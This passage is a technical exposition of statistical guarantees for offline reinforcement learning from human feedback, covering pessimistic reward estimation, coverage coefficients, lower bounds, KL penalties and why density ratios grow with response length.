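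The pessimistic rule picks a4, although the data contains no comparisons of a4 with anything. The features of a4 are the difference between those of a1 and a2, and the data contains 9,999 comparisons of that pair. The density ratio for a4 is therefore infinite, but its class coefficient is n/(n − 1), almost exactly 1. For a1 the coefficient is about n, which offsets the decrease in f, so its penalty stays near 4 at every sample size. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, the penalty on a4 would exceed its fitted reward of 0.10, and the rule would usually pick a3 and lose 0.1.

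Zhu and colleagues also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running the simulation 100 times at each sample size. The error of the fitted weights, measured on the recorded pairs, shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The plain policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's loss went towards zero.

The construction is artificial in that labellers compare a2 with a3 only once, however large n becomes, so the distribution of pairs changes with n. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, point out that for any fixed distribution in a bandit, maximum likelihood converges to the true rewards, and the plain policy's loss goes to zero. They argue that the changing distribution imitates problems in which the number of comparisons is similar to the number of features and some features are much rarer than others. Preference data for language models is closer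 to that situation than to a fixed bandit with unlimited samples, since labellers rarely see the same prompt and response many times.

### The lower bound

A matching lower bound, Theorem 3.10, shows that no other method can remove the coefficient in the worst case. The bound covers problems in which √C, with v = 0, is at most some number Λ ≥ 2. If d > 6 and n exceeds a constant times dΛ², then for some choice of features, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on at least one of these problems.

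The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response y3 has reward zero, and labellers compare the other two only with y3. A fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve y1 and the rest involve y2. On each prompt, the reward of y1 is either slightly above or slightly below that of y2. Every prompt has its own features, so comparisons on one prompt don't help determine whether y1 or y2 has the higher reward on another.

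For example, with d = 30, Λ = 10 and a million comparisons, there are ten prompts with 100,000 comparisons each, and only 2,000 of each prompt's comparisons involve y1. The standard error of y1's estimated reward is about 0.045. If the rewards of y1 and y2 differ by less than that, any method will often choose the wrong response. The formula Λ√(d/n) gives 0.055, close to this standard error.

The upper and lower bounds agree on how the loss depends on C, d and n, so no algorithm can improve on the √C dependence for every problem with that coefficient. An algorithm may still do much better on a particular problem, because a large C does not make every problem hard. The theorem uses the coefficient computed from features, so it does not show that errors must grow with the density ratio, and in the four-action problem they do not.

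### The constant γ

The upper bound also contains 1/γ. Lemma 3.1 defines

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)).

With LB = 5, this is about 1/150. The proof in the appendix uses 2LB instead of LB, and 2LB is the correct exponent for the argument. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. The paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs also uses 2LB. With that exponent, γ is about 1/22,000 at LB = 5.

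| LB | 1/γ as Lemma 3.1 defines it | 1/γ as the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |

The number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows with 1/γ², so a factor of 150 multiplies it by 22,500.

The exponential comes from the shape of the sigmoid. When two rewards differ by 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a labeller who picks the better response every time gives almost no evidence on whether the difference is 8, 10 or 12. Since γ is the curvature at the largest difference that the reward family allows, it can be far smaller than the curvature for ordinary data, which is 0.20 for a pair whose rewards differ by 1 and 0.045 for a difference of 3.

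γ and C measure different problems. C depends on which pairs labellers compared, and a developer can lower it by collecting pairs that differ in the directions the target needs. γ depends only on the scale of the rewards, so it stays the same even if all the responses come from the target policy. Either can be bad while the other is fine. A dataset can have a C of a million with rewards between −1 and 1, or a C of 1 with rewards so far apart that γ is tiny.

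The lower bound doesn't show whether the exponential factor is necessary, because its construction uses B = 1 and features of length at most 1, which make γ a moderate constant. The factor remained standard in later work. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) has a factor of e^B in its bound, where B limits the reward, and attributes it to the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model.

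### Rankings and rewards that add up

The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, ranked several responses to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward to the pairs as though they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a bound of the same form, where Σ is averaged over all the pairs and n is the number of rankings.

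Fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead is more efficient for large n because the estimate has a smaller variance. In simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine responses, it gave smaller errors than splitting, and the gap was wider for nine. But the provable bound for whole rankings is worse by an extra factor of K², which Zhu and colleagues suspect is a weakness of their proof.

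The theorem also extends to rewards that add up over H steps, with labellers comparing whole sequences. The coefficient then uses the summed features of each sequence. Two total rewards can differ by as much as 2HLB, so 1/γ can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. If each of 100 tokens can contribute up to 0.1 in either direction, the totals can differ by 20, and 1/γ is about 485 million. This growth is separate from any growth in the coefficient, and it disappears if the total reward stays within a fixed range at every length.

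### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that training never changes the features. In practice, developers usually train the whole reward network, which changes the features too. Zhu and colleagues leave confidence sets for changing features as an open problem. They do prove an estimation bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it includes a term proportional to the largest second derivative of the reward, and that term does not shrink as n grows.

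Algorithm 1 is also hard to run on a neural network. The minimum over the confidence set no longer has a closed form, and finding the best policy requires searching over every possible response to every prompt. Even with linear rewards, the penalty depends on features averaged over all prompts, so the best response to one prompt depends on the responses chosen for the others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not be possible to implement directly, and they point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

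*Iterative Data Smoothing* adds that a neural network's rewards may have no upper limit, in which case a response that wins its only comparison gets an infinite estimated reward that no finite penalty can offset. In a simulation with 60 comparisons, 10 or 20 arms and unbounded rewards, pessimistic MLE over-optimised just as the plain method did, though the simulation used only one random seed. The paper's alternative repeatedly replaces each label with a mixture of the old label and the model's predicted probability. Labels of rare pairs then drift towards one half before the model has learned much from them, while the estimated rewards for common pairs have time to approach their true values.

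Others kept the confidence set and approximated it. Zhang and colleagues use the last-layer vectors of a trained reward model as fixed features and search an ellipsoid for the worst weights on them. Their justification assumes an infinitely wide network. Their matrix sums the vectors of individual responses rather than the differences between them, so in the two-response example the shared first feature would appear well covered. But they also subtract the rewards of reference responses, which removes the shared part, much as v does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar set, again with linear rewards, to interpret its penalty as pessimism. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the explicit set and trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy optimized for high ones.

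The theorem compares only expected rewards, for a policy that gives one response to each prompt. Real training adds a KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis provides a rationale for it, because the penalty keeps the policy near the data used to train the reward model. But the KL penalty and pessimism can lead to different choices. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic score ranks a4 first, while a KL penalty towards a policy that produced the data would rule a4 out, because that policy never chooses it.

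The plain method's failure also depends on the absence of a KL penalty. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that with this penalty the plain estimate is enough under partial coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy then stays within a factor of e^(1/η) of the initial model's probabilities. This factor is about 22,000 for η = 0.1 and grows without limit as η goes to zero, where the policy becomes greedy again. Pessimism can still tighten the bound. In problems with many steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) uses it to replace an exponential dependence on 1/η with a polynomial one.

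## Guarantees for whole responses and general reward models, 2023 to early 2024

The linear theorem of January 2023 requires fixed features, leaves out the KL penalty, and assumes that every response has a true reward. Over the following year, theorists addressed each of these limitations. They kept pessimism and a bound that grows with √(C/n), but changed the definition of C and therefore what the data must cover.

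### General reward models

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaced the weighted sum of features with any family G of reward functions, such as neural networks. Labellers compare two trajectories, each a full sequence τ of states and actions over H steps. For a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), the state is the text so far, and a trajectory is a prompt with its complete response. The reward r*(τ) is assigned to the whole trajectory and need not be a sum of rewards for single tokens.

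The two trajectories in a pair, τ1 and τ2, come from behaviour policies μ1 and μ2, and τ1 is preferred with probability Φ(r*(τ1) − r*(τ2)). Φ can be any increasing function, and the sigmoid gives the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem assumes that the reward class G contains the true reward r* and that all rewards in G lie between 0 and r_max. It also assumes that the learner knows how actions change the state, which is true for text because each new token is added to the end.

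The algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows:

1. Fit a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of every r in G whose log-likelihood on the data is within ζ of the maximum.
3. Score each policy π by the smallest value of E_π[r] − E_ρ[r] over this set, and return the policy with the highest score.

Here ρ is a reference distribution over trajectories, with the same purpose as the reference vector in the linear theorem. The linear algorithm built its confidence set from the covariance of the features, while this one uses a likelihood threshold, which works for any family of reward functions. The threshold ζ is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is roughly the number of distinguishable preference functions that G can produce. For linear rewards with d features, log N is about d log n.

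For a candidate reward r, let e(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ) be its error. The shift coefficient is

C = max over r in G of (E_π*[e] − E_ρ[e])² / E_μ1,μ2[(e(τ1) − e(τ2))²],

where only candidates that underestimate the target's advantage over ρ count. The denominator is the average squared error in the reward difference on pairs like those in the data. The numerator is the squared error in the target's advantage over the reference. C is therefore large when some candidate fits the comparisons well but badly underestimates that advantage. (Zhan and colleagues define their coefficient as the square root of this C.)

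Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × κ × √(C log(N/δ)/n).

J is the expected reward without a KL penalty, and the target can be any policy. The constant κ is one divided by the smallest slope of Φ between −r_max and r_max. For the sigmoid, κ corresponds to 1/γ in the linear theorem.

The pessimistic part of the proof is the same as before and leaves only the error under the target to bound. The new part shows that every reward in the confidence set predicts nearly the right win probabilities on pairs like the recorded ones, because its likelihood is close to the maximum. Dividing the error in probability by the smallest slope of Φ bounds the error in the reward difference, which is how κ enters. C then converts this error on the data into an error under the target.

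Step 3 is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty. The reward model is then trained to fit the comparisons while giving the current policy a low score relative to ρ, and the policy is trained to raise that score.

### From the class coefficient to the density ratio

If ρ is μ2, the largest density ratio over whole trajectories limits the coefficient:

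C ≤ C_tr = max over τ of π*(τ)/μ1(τ).

The proof takes two steps. First, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the numerator of C is at most the average of (e(τ1) − e(τ2))² with τ1 drawn from the target and τ2 from μ2. Second, the denominator is the same average with τ1 drawn from μ1, and changing the distribution of τ1 from μ1 to the target multiplies that average by at most C_tr.

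C can be much smaller than C_tr when G is restricted. For linear rewards, a version of C computed on the recorded pairs is no larger than the coefficient in the linear theorem, so the general theorem recovers that result up to logarithmic factors. C is also zero when the target is the reference ρ. If ρ is one of the behaviour policies, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as that behaviour policy with probability 1 − δ, under any coverage. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using a behaviour policy as ρ.

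When G contains every possible function, C depends only on the density ratio. Zhan and colleagues give C_tr as the value in this worst case, but the exact value is somewhat lower. If both trajectories come from μ and ρ is also μ, C is (average density ratio − 1)/2. In the earlier two-response example, the largest ratio is 5 and the average is about 2.8, so C is 0.89. The difference matters little when coverage is poor. If the target always writes a response that has probability 1/1,000 under μ, C_tr is 1,000 and C is about 500.

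### Why covering every step is not enough

Offline reinforcement learning usually measures coverage one step at a time. The per-step coefficient C_st, which is the C* of 2021, is the largest density ratio of any state-action pair at any step. It is never larger than C_tr and can be far smaller. If the policy that generated the data takes the target policy's action with probability 1/2 at each of 20 steps, independently, C_st is 2 and C_tr is 2^20, or about a million.

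A guarantee in terms of C_st would therefore be much better, but Zhan and colleagues proved that none is possible for comparisons of whole trajectories. The core of their construction can be shown with H = 2, using answers of two sentences, each either plain (a) or a joke (b). Labellers only compare ab with ba. Of the two possible reward functions, one gives a point for each plain sentence and the other gives a point for each joke.

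| Answer | In the data | Reward if plain sentences are good | Reward if jokes are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | yes | 1 | 1 |
| ba | yes | 1 | 1 |
| aa | no | 2 | 0 |
| bb | no | 0 | 2 |

Under either reward function, ab and ba are equally good, so each label is equally likely to favor either one and gives no information about which function is true. Yet the best answer is aa under one function and bb under the other. For any policy, the expected rewards under the two functions add up to 2, while the optimal rewards add up to 4. The learner's policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at least 1 under at least one of the functions, no matter how many comparisons of ab with ba the data contain.

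If the data contains ab and ba equally often, each kind of sentence appears half the time in each position, and C_st is only 2. With a reward for each sentence, a single answer would show which kind is good. Coverage of single steps is therefore enough for step-by-step rewards but not for preferences between whole responses, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. The trajectory coefficient C_tr is infinite because neither aa nor bb occurs in the data. C is also infinite if G contains both reward functions, because the wrong one fits the comparisons perfectly. Comparisons of aa with ab would distinguish the two.

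In the formal result, Theorem 2, the worst-case loss stays above a fixed constant for every n when C_st is at least 2. The workshop version of the paper, *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), had a different lower bound, which allowed the loss to shrink with more data. For C_st = C ≥ 2, that bound was about √(C^(H−1)(C − 1)/n), capped at C − 1. With C = 2 and H = 20, it falls to 0.1 at about 52 million comparisons. The workshop bound allowed arbitrary rewards on whole trajectories, whereas Theorem 2 holds even if rewards add up over steps.

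Theorem 3 shows that the dependence on C_tr is necessary too. In the proof, one trajectory has probability 1/C in the data, and its reward is either slightly above or slightly below that of all the others. With C = 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, only about 200 compare this trajectory with a different one. The standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14, so the learner cannot reliably detect a smaller difference. The worst-case loss is at least of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, which matches the upper bound in its dependence on C_tr and n. This lower bound allows any reward function on trajectories, so the loss can be smaller when the reward function comes from a restricted family, as the linear theorem showed.

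Per-step coverage is enough if labellers compare single actions instead. They see one state and two actions, and prefer the action that would lead to a higher total reward if an optimal policy took over afterwards. The data must cover the states the optimal policy visits and its actions there, and must also include the alternative actions. Zhan and colleagues also assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. The algorithm then needs no pessimism, and the exponential constant depends on how much one action can matter rather than on the total reward. For text, however, labellers would have to judge an unfinished response by how well the best possible writer could complete it.

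### The KL penalty and two forms of pessimism

In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues returned to linear rewards but included the KL penalty in J(π). Their Theorem 1 covers two ways of being pessimistic. As in the linear theorem, φ̄_π is a policy's average feature vector, v is the reference vector and Σ is the covariance of the feature differences. M is Σ + (λ/n)I, and |u| is √(uᵀM⁻¹u), which is large when u points in a direction that the comparisons rarely cover.

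Option I subtracts the KL penalty from the linear theorem's pessimistic score, which already penalises the policy's average features. It picks the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − β|φ̄_π − v|/√n − η × KL(π ‖ π0).

Option II lowers the reward of each response separately, to r̂(x, y) − β|φ(x, y) − v|/√n, and then uses the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective for this lower reward. With β of order √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²), the bounds for a target π are as follows, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

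- Option I: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β|φ̄_π − v|/√n.
- Option II: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β E_π[|φ(x, y) − v|]/√n − η × KL(π ‖ π̂).

The uncertainty term is smaller for Option I because the length of an average vector is never more than the average length of the vectors (Jensen's inequality). The bound for Option II subtracts a KL term, which can offset some of this difference, but the size of the KL term depends on the learned policy and is not known beforehand. The KL weight does not appear in the bound for Option I, so in this theorem the KL penalty neither lowers the coefficient nor speeds up learning.

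To see how different the results can be, suppose π0 writes three answers with probability 1/3 each: one correct and formal, one correct and casual, and one wrong and neutral in style. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The fitted reward is accurate, but labellers never compared different styles, so being fully formal or fully casual carries a penalty of 3. Let η be 1 and v be the average features of π0, whose style is neutral on average.

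| Policy | Probability of the wrong answer | Expected reward | KL from π0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model π0 | 33% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Option I | 16% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Option II | 79% | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.22 |

Under Option I, the model can give both correct answers more often without penalty, because the average style stays neutral. Option II subtracts 3 from each correct answer's score, which leaves both at −2, below the wrong answer's 0. The resulting model is much worse than the one it started from.

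With probability at least 1 − δ, Option I cannot do this, because it keeps the linear theorem's guarantee relative to a reference policy π_ref. If v is the average feature vector of π_ref, the penalty on π_ref is zero, and using π_ref as the target in the bound gives J(π_ref) − J(π̂) ≤ 0 whatever the coverage. When π_ref is π0, the true expected reward of π̂ therefore exceeds that of π0 by at least η times the KL divergence of π̂ from π0. The argument fails under Option II because the feature vectors of individual responses differ from v, so even π_ref has a positive penalty.

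Option II is nevertheless easier to use because it gives each response a single adjusted reward, which a developer can pass directly to PPO. Xiong and colleagues also derive a version for DPO.

### Preferences without a reward function

Both theorems assume that a reward explains the preferences, which rules out cycles. Suppose three labellers rank responses A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No reward function can give A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. In February 2024, Ye, Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows such cycles (*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*). They also note that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly in practice, although random disagreement between labellers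 would lower this figure too.

Their learner estimates a preference function P*(x, y1, y2), the probability that y1 beats y2 on prompt x. In practice this can be a language model that reads the prompt and both responses. With no reward to maximise, the goal is to do well against an opponent policy π2. The objective, with the KL weight in the form used here, is

J(π1, π2) = probability that π1 beats π2 − η × KL(π1 ‖ π0) + η × KL(π2 ‖ π0).

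The target π* is the equilibrium of this game, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. Both sides use π* there, so J(π*, π*) is 1/2. In the example with the cycle, if π0 writes A, B and C equally often, so does π*. The loss of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*, π*) minus the value of π̂ against its strongest opponent. When η is close to zero, a loss of at most ε means π̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons against every opponent.

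The algorithm fits P̂ by maximum likelihood from a finite family 𝒫 that contains P*. It keeps every P in 𝒫 whose squared differences from P̂ on the recorded pairs add up to no more than β²/2, and picks the policy with the best value under the worst remaining P and the worst opponent. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 4β√(C/n), where β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ).

With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, 4β is about 23. If C is 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 54,000 comparisons. The bound has no exponential constant like κ or 1/γ because the objective is already a win probability, so the proof does not convert errors in probability into errors in reward.

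The coefficient is

C = max over π2 and over P in 𝒫 of (E_x[P(x, π*, π2) − P̂(x, π*, π2)])² / E_μ1,μ2[(P(x, y1, y2) − P̂(x, y1, y2))²].

- P(x, π*, π2) is the probability, according to P, that a response from the target beats one from the opponent. The numerator is the squared difference between P and P̂ on this win rate. Averaging over prompts and responses comes before squaring, so differences can cancel.
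- The denominator is the average squared difference between P and P̂ on the pairs that labellers compared.
- The maximum over P finds the candidate that is hardest to rule out with the data. Since the formula uses P̂, the coefficient depends on the labels as well as on the policies.
- The maximum over π2 finds the opponent for which coverage is worst.

Because of the last maximum, the data must cover the target paired with every possible opponent, not just the target alone. Game theorists call this unilateral coverage. The error that remains in the proof is for the target against whichever opponent is strongest under the pessimistic estimate. Nobody knows this opponent in advance, so the theorem allows for all of them.

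The two theorems differ in the earlier example with three responses, where labellers compared y1 with y2 in 999 of 1,000 cases and with y3 once, and the target almost always writes y1. In Zhan and colleagues' theorem, C is about 1 if ρ is the distribution of the responses compared with y1. Ye and colleagues' theorem allows an opponent that almost always writes y3. If 𝒫 is rich enough that nothing about y3 can be inferred from results against y2, C is about 1,000, and reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 54 million comparisons instead of 54,000. Ye and colleagues' guarantee is also stronger. A reward-based theorem compares the learned policy only with y1, so it can hold even if y3 is better, whereas an equilibrium policy must also do well against y3.

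Ye and colleagues also prove a refined bound for the same algorithm. Instead of the maximum over opponents, it uses the opponent π2 that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is 4β√(C/n) for π2, and the second is the amount by which π2 is weaker than the strongest opponent under the pessimistic estimate. The KL penalty on the opponent can make the second term small. If π0 writes y3 once in 2,000 responses, ignoring y3 adds only about 0.01 to the bound for η = 0.1, because the penalty is large for an opponent that moves towards such a rare response. For η = 0.01, it adds about 0.4. A further variant penalises each prompt separately and, like Option II, has a larger coefficient and subtracts a KL term.

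### The coefficients compared

The table gives C as it appears in √(C/n), leaving out the other constants.

| Theorem | Coefficient C | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, general rewards | Squared error in the target's advantage over ρ, divided by squared error on the data | The target relative to ρ, as whole responses |
| Xiong and colleagues, Option I | Squared length of φ̄_π − v | Directions in which the target's average features differ from v |
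| Xiong and colleagues, Option II | Squared average length of φ(x, y) − v | Directions in which the target's individual responses differ from v |
| Ye and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Squared error in the target's win rate against the worst opponent, divided by squared error on the data | The target paired with every opponent |
| Ye and colleagues, refined bound | The same ratio for one chosen opponent | The target paired with an opponent close to the strongest |

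## Why the coefficient grows with response length

The theorems of 2023 and early 2024 treat a whole response as one choice, so the density ratios behind their coefficients compare the probabilities that two policies assign to the same complete response. Each ratio is a product of per-token ratios, so it can be enormous for a long response even when the policies differ only slightly at each token.

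### Log ratios add over tokens

A language model writes a response of H tokens one at a time. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the text so far:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_H|x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

The density ratio π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) is therefore a product of H token ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the target gives each token of some response about 10% more probability than the behaviour policy does, for example 0.55 instead of 0.50. Each token then adds about 0.1 nats to this sum. After 250 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of English, the sum is about 25 nats and the density ratio is about e^25, or 7 × 10^10.

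This product was a familiar obstacle in offline reinforcement learning. The oldest way to estimate the value of a policy from another policy's data is importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded total reward by the density ratio of its trajectory. If the ratio at each step can be as large as c, the ratio for the trajectory can be as large as c^H, and the error bound grows with √(c^H/n). Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. It disappears if c is no more than about 1 + 1/H, because (1 + 1/H)^H stays below 2.72. But for a 250-token response, the target policy could then raise any token's probability by at most about 0.4% of its value, so it would have to stay very close to the behaviour policy.

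### The average ratio is at least exp(KL)

The KL divergence gives a lower limit on the average density ratio through Jensen's inequality, which for the exponential function means that the average of e^z is never less than e raised to the average of z. With z = log(π*/μ),

E_π*[π*/μ] = E_π*[exp(log(π*/μ))] ≥ exp(E_π*[log(π*/μ)]) = exp(KL(π* ‖ μ)).

In the earlier example with two responses, exp(KL) is 1.7, the average ratio is 2.8 and the largest is 5.

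The three numbers become very different for long responses. As an example, a toy language has two tokens, A and B, and each policy picks every token independently. The behaviour policy picks A half the time and the target policy picks it 72% of the time, so the KL divergence is 0.1 nats per token.

| Tokens | exp(KL) | Average ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 150 | 7,000 | 8 × 10^7 |
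| 250 | 8 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^39 |

The response that consists only of A has the largest ratio. The average ratio is far above exp(KL) because the log ratio varies between responses, and the exponential gives the highest values most of the weight. Variation between prompts has the same effect. If the divergence is 0 on half of the prompts and 50 nats on the other half, its average is 25 nats, but the average ratio is at least 2.6 × 10^21.

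A measured KL divergence therefore gives a lower bound on the average density ratio, but no upper bound. The inequality requires the divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy, not the reverse.

### What this does to the sample size

Ye and colleagues bound the loss by 4β√(C/n), with β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ). Suppose log(|𝒫|/δ) is 10, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidate preference functions at δ = 0.05. Then β² is 20, and making the bound equal to 0.1 takes

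n = 16β²C/0.1² = 32,000 × C

comparisons. With C = 1 this is 32,000, an ordinary dataset. With C = e^25 it is about 2 × 10^15. At 0.1 nats per token, every 7 extra tokens double the required number of comparisons, and every 23 multiply it by ten.

A bound can also be too large to be informative. In this theorem, that happens once it reaches 1/2, because the initial model π0 already has a loss of at most 1/2. Its loss can't be higher because the equilibrium value is 1/2, a win probability can't be negative, π0 incurs no KL penalty, and the penalty on its opponent can only raise π0's value. Getting the bound below 1/2 takes more than 1,280 × C comparisons. A million comparisons are enough only if C is below 781, so that ln C is below 6.7 nats, which allows responses of 66 tokens at 0.1 nats per token. For C = e^25, it takes about 9 × 10^13 comparisons. In a theorem about expected rewards between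 0 and R, the bound is uninformative once it reaches R.

Jiang and Xie warn against reporting only how an error falls with n and treating everything else as a constant, a habit common in neighbouring fields. Here the bound falls like 1/√n at every response length, so whether the guarantee is meaningful depends on the coverage coefficient, which that habit would treat as a constant.

Ye and colleagues concluded that the coefficient "probably explodes" for real language models, and that nobody should expect to learn the optimal policy from a fixed dataset. Their evidence consists of density ratios and KL divergences between models. The conclusion follows from this evidence only if the policies they measured resemble the target in the theorem and the theorem's class coefficient is about as large as the density ratio, neither of which is guaranteed.

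### The KL penalty caps one ratio at any length

Suppose that π0 wrote the data, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the target is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. Then

π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/η)/Z(x).

The density ratio is at most exp(R/η), however long the response. Its numerator, exp(r/η), is at most exp(R/η). Its denominator, Z(x), is the average of exp(r/η) over the initial model's responses, which is at least 1 because no reward is negative. Wu, Yang and colleagues used the same bound to show that the plain estimate can succeed under a KL penalty.

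The token log ratios still add up, but their sum can't exceed R/η. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, so the tokens of a 250-token response contribute at most 0.04 nats each on average, and those of a 2,500-token response at most 0.004. The sum can also be concentrated in one token. If a prompt asks a yes-or-no question and only the verdict affects the reward, the target differs from π0 at the token that gives the verdict, then continues exactly as π0 would.

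In the toy language, let the reward be the fraction of tokens that are A, which lies between 0 and 1 at any length. With η = 0.1 and 250 tokens, one more A raises the reward by only 0.004, and the optimal policy picks A 51% of the time. Its divergence from an even split is 0.05 nats for the whole response. The target that picks A 72% of the time, whose divergence is 25 nats, can't be optimal for this objective.

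The cap removes the dependence on length, but it can still be very large:

| R | η | Cap on the ratio | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1, at 32,000 × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 87,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 7 × 10^8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^17 |

The last row is worse than the 25 nats from which the argument began. (The last column borrows Ye and colleagues' constants for illustration, since their preferences lie between 0 and 1.)

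The true ratio is often well below the cap. If a fraction p of the initial model's responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, then Z is at least p × exp(1/η), so the ratio is at most 1/p. If one response in ten is good, the ratio can't exceed 10 at any length or KL weight. But p can shrink as responses get longer. If a good answer needs 50 correct steps and the initial model gets each right with probability 0.9, independently, p is 0.5% and the limit is 194. With 200 such steps, 1/p is 1.4 × 10^9, so for η = 0.1 the cap of 22,000 is the tighter limit.

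When the cap is the binding limit, the target may perform poorly. Suppose one response in a billion earns the reward. With η = 0.1, the target raises this probability by a factor of 22,000, to about 2 in 100,000. The KL penalty keeps the coefficient moderate by limiting how much the target can raise the probability of rare successes, so matching the target guarantees very little reward.

Other targets have no cap. The theorems without a KL penalty hold for any target, and the natural choice is a policy that always produces the single best response. If the behaviour policy gives each of that response's 250 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole response with probability 4 × 10^−12, and the density ratio is 3 × 10^11. Now suppose that one in ten of the behaviour policy's responses is just as good. A target that produces only these good responses, in the same proportions as the behaviour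 policy, gets the same reward with a density ratio of 10. Much of the first target's ratio therefore came from requiring one particular wording. Since the theorems allow any comparison policy, the second target gives a far stronger guarantee from the same data.

The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' main theorem can also be enormous because it takes the maximum over every possible opponent. The KL penalty caps the ratio for the equilibrium policy at exp(1/η), but the maximum still includes an opponent that always generates the rarest response. In the toy language, suppose the target, the initial model and the behaviour policy all pick A half the time, so the target is covered perfectly. Each 250-token response has probability 2^−250. If the family 𝒫 contains every possible preference function, the coefficient is about half of 2^250, or 9 × 10^74. Their refined bound avoids this because it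 can use the opponent that is strongest under the pessimistic estimate. That opponent is also subject to a KL penalty, so its ratio to π0 is at most exp(1/η). If π0 generated both responses, the ratio for the pair is at most exp(2/η), or 5 × 10^8 for η = 0.1, regardless of length.

### Data from another model

The cap concerns π*/π0, while the theorems need π*/μ. The two differ whenever a model other than π0 wrote the data:

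π*/μ = (π*/π0) × (π0/μ).

Under the assumptions above, the first factor is at most exp(R/η), but the second has no similar bound. Two models from different developers may differ in word choice, punctuation and how they open paragraphs, and each difference adds to the log ratio whether or not it affects the reward. The sum grows as the text gets longer.

Suppose that each token of a response has a log-probability 0.1 nats higher under π0 than under μ, and that R = 1 and η = 0.1.

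| Tokens | Largest possible π*/π0 | π0/μ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22,000 | 150 | 3 × 10^6 |
| 250 | 22,000 | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 | 6 × 10^47 |

KL(π* ‖ μ) equals KL(π* ‖ π0) plus the average of log(π0/μ) under the target. The second term can be negative and is not a KL divergence, because the average is over the target's responses instead of the initial model's. If a stronger model wrote the data and writes much like the target, μ may cover the target better than π0 would. Using another model's responses is therefore harmful only when that model is further from the target than π0 is.

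The density ratios that Ye and colleagues cite from training runs compare a trained policy with its own initial model, which is the first factor. Their own case study compares a larger model that wrote the data with a smaller model to be trained, which is the second factor.

A developer can limit the second factor, π0/μ, by mixing the sources of responses. If π0 writes a fraction w of the responses and other models write the rest, then μ(y|x) is at least w × π0(y|x) for every response, so π0/μ is at most 1/w. If π0 writes a tenth of the responses, the full density ratio is at most 10 × exp(R/η) at any length. For Zhan, Uehara and colleagues' theorem, only one of the two responses in each pair needs to come from such a mixture, provided that the distribution of the other response serves as the reference.

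### Rewards that grow with length

The cap also doesn't prevent the growth if R rises with the number of tokens. Suppose each token can add at most 0.1 to the reward. The reward for a 250-token response can then reach 25, and for η = 1 the cap is e^25, the same number as at the start.

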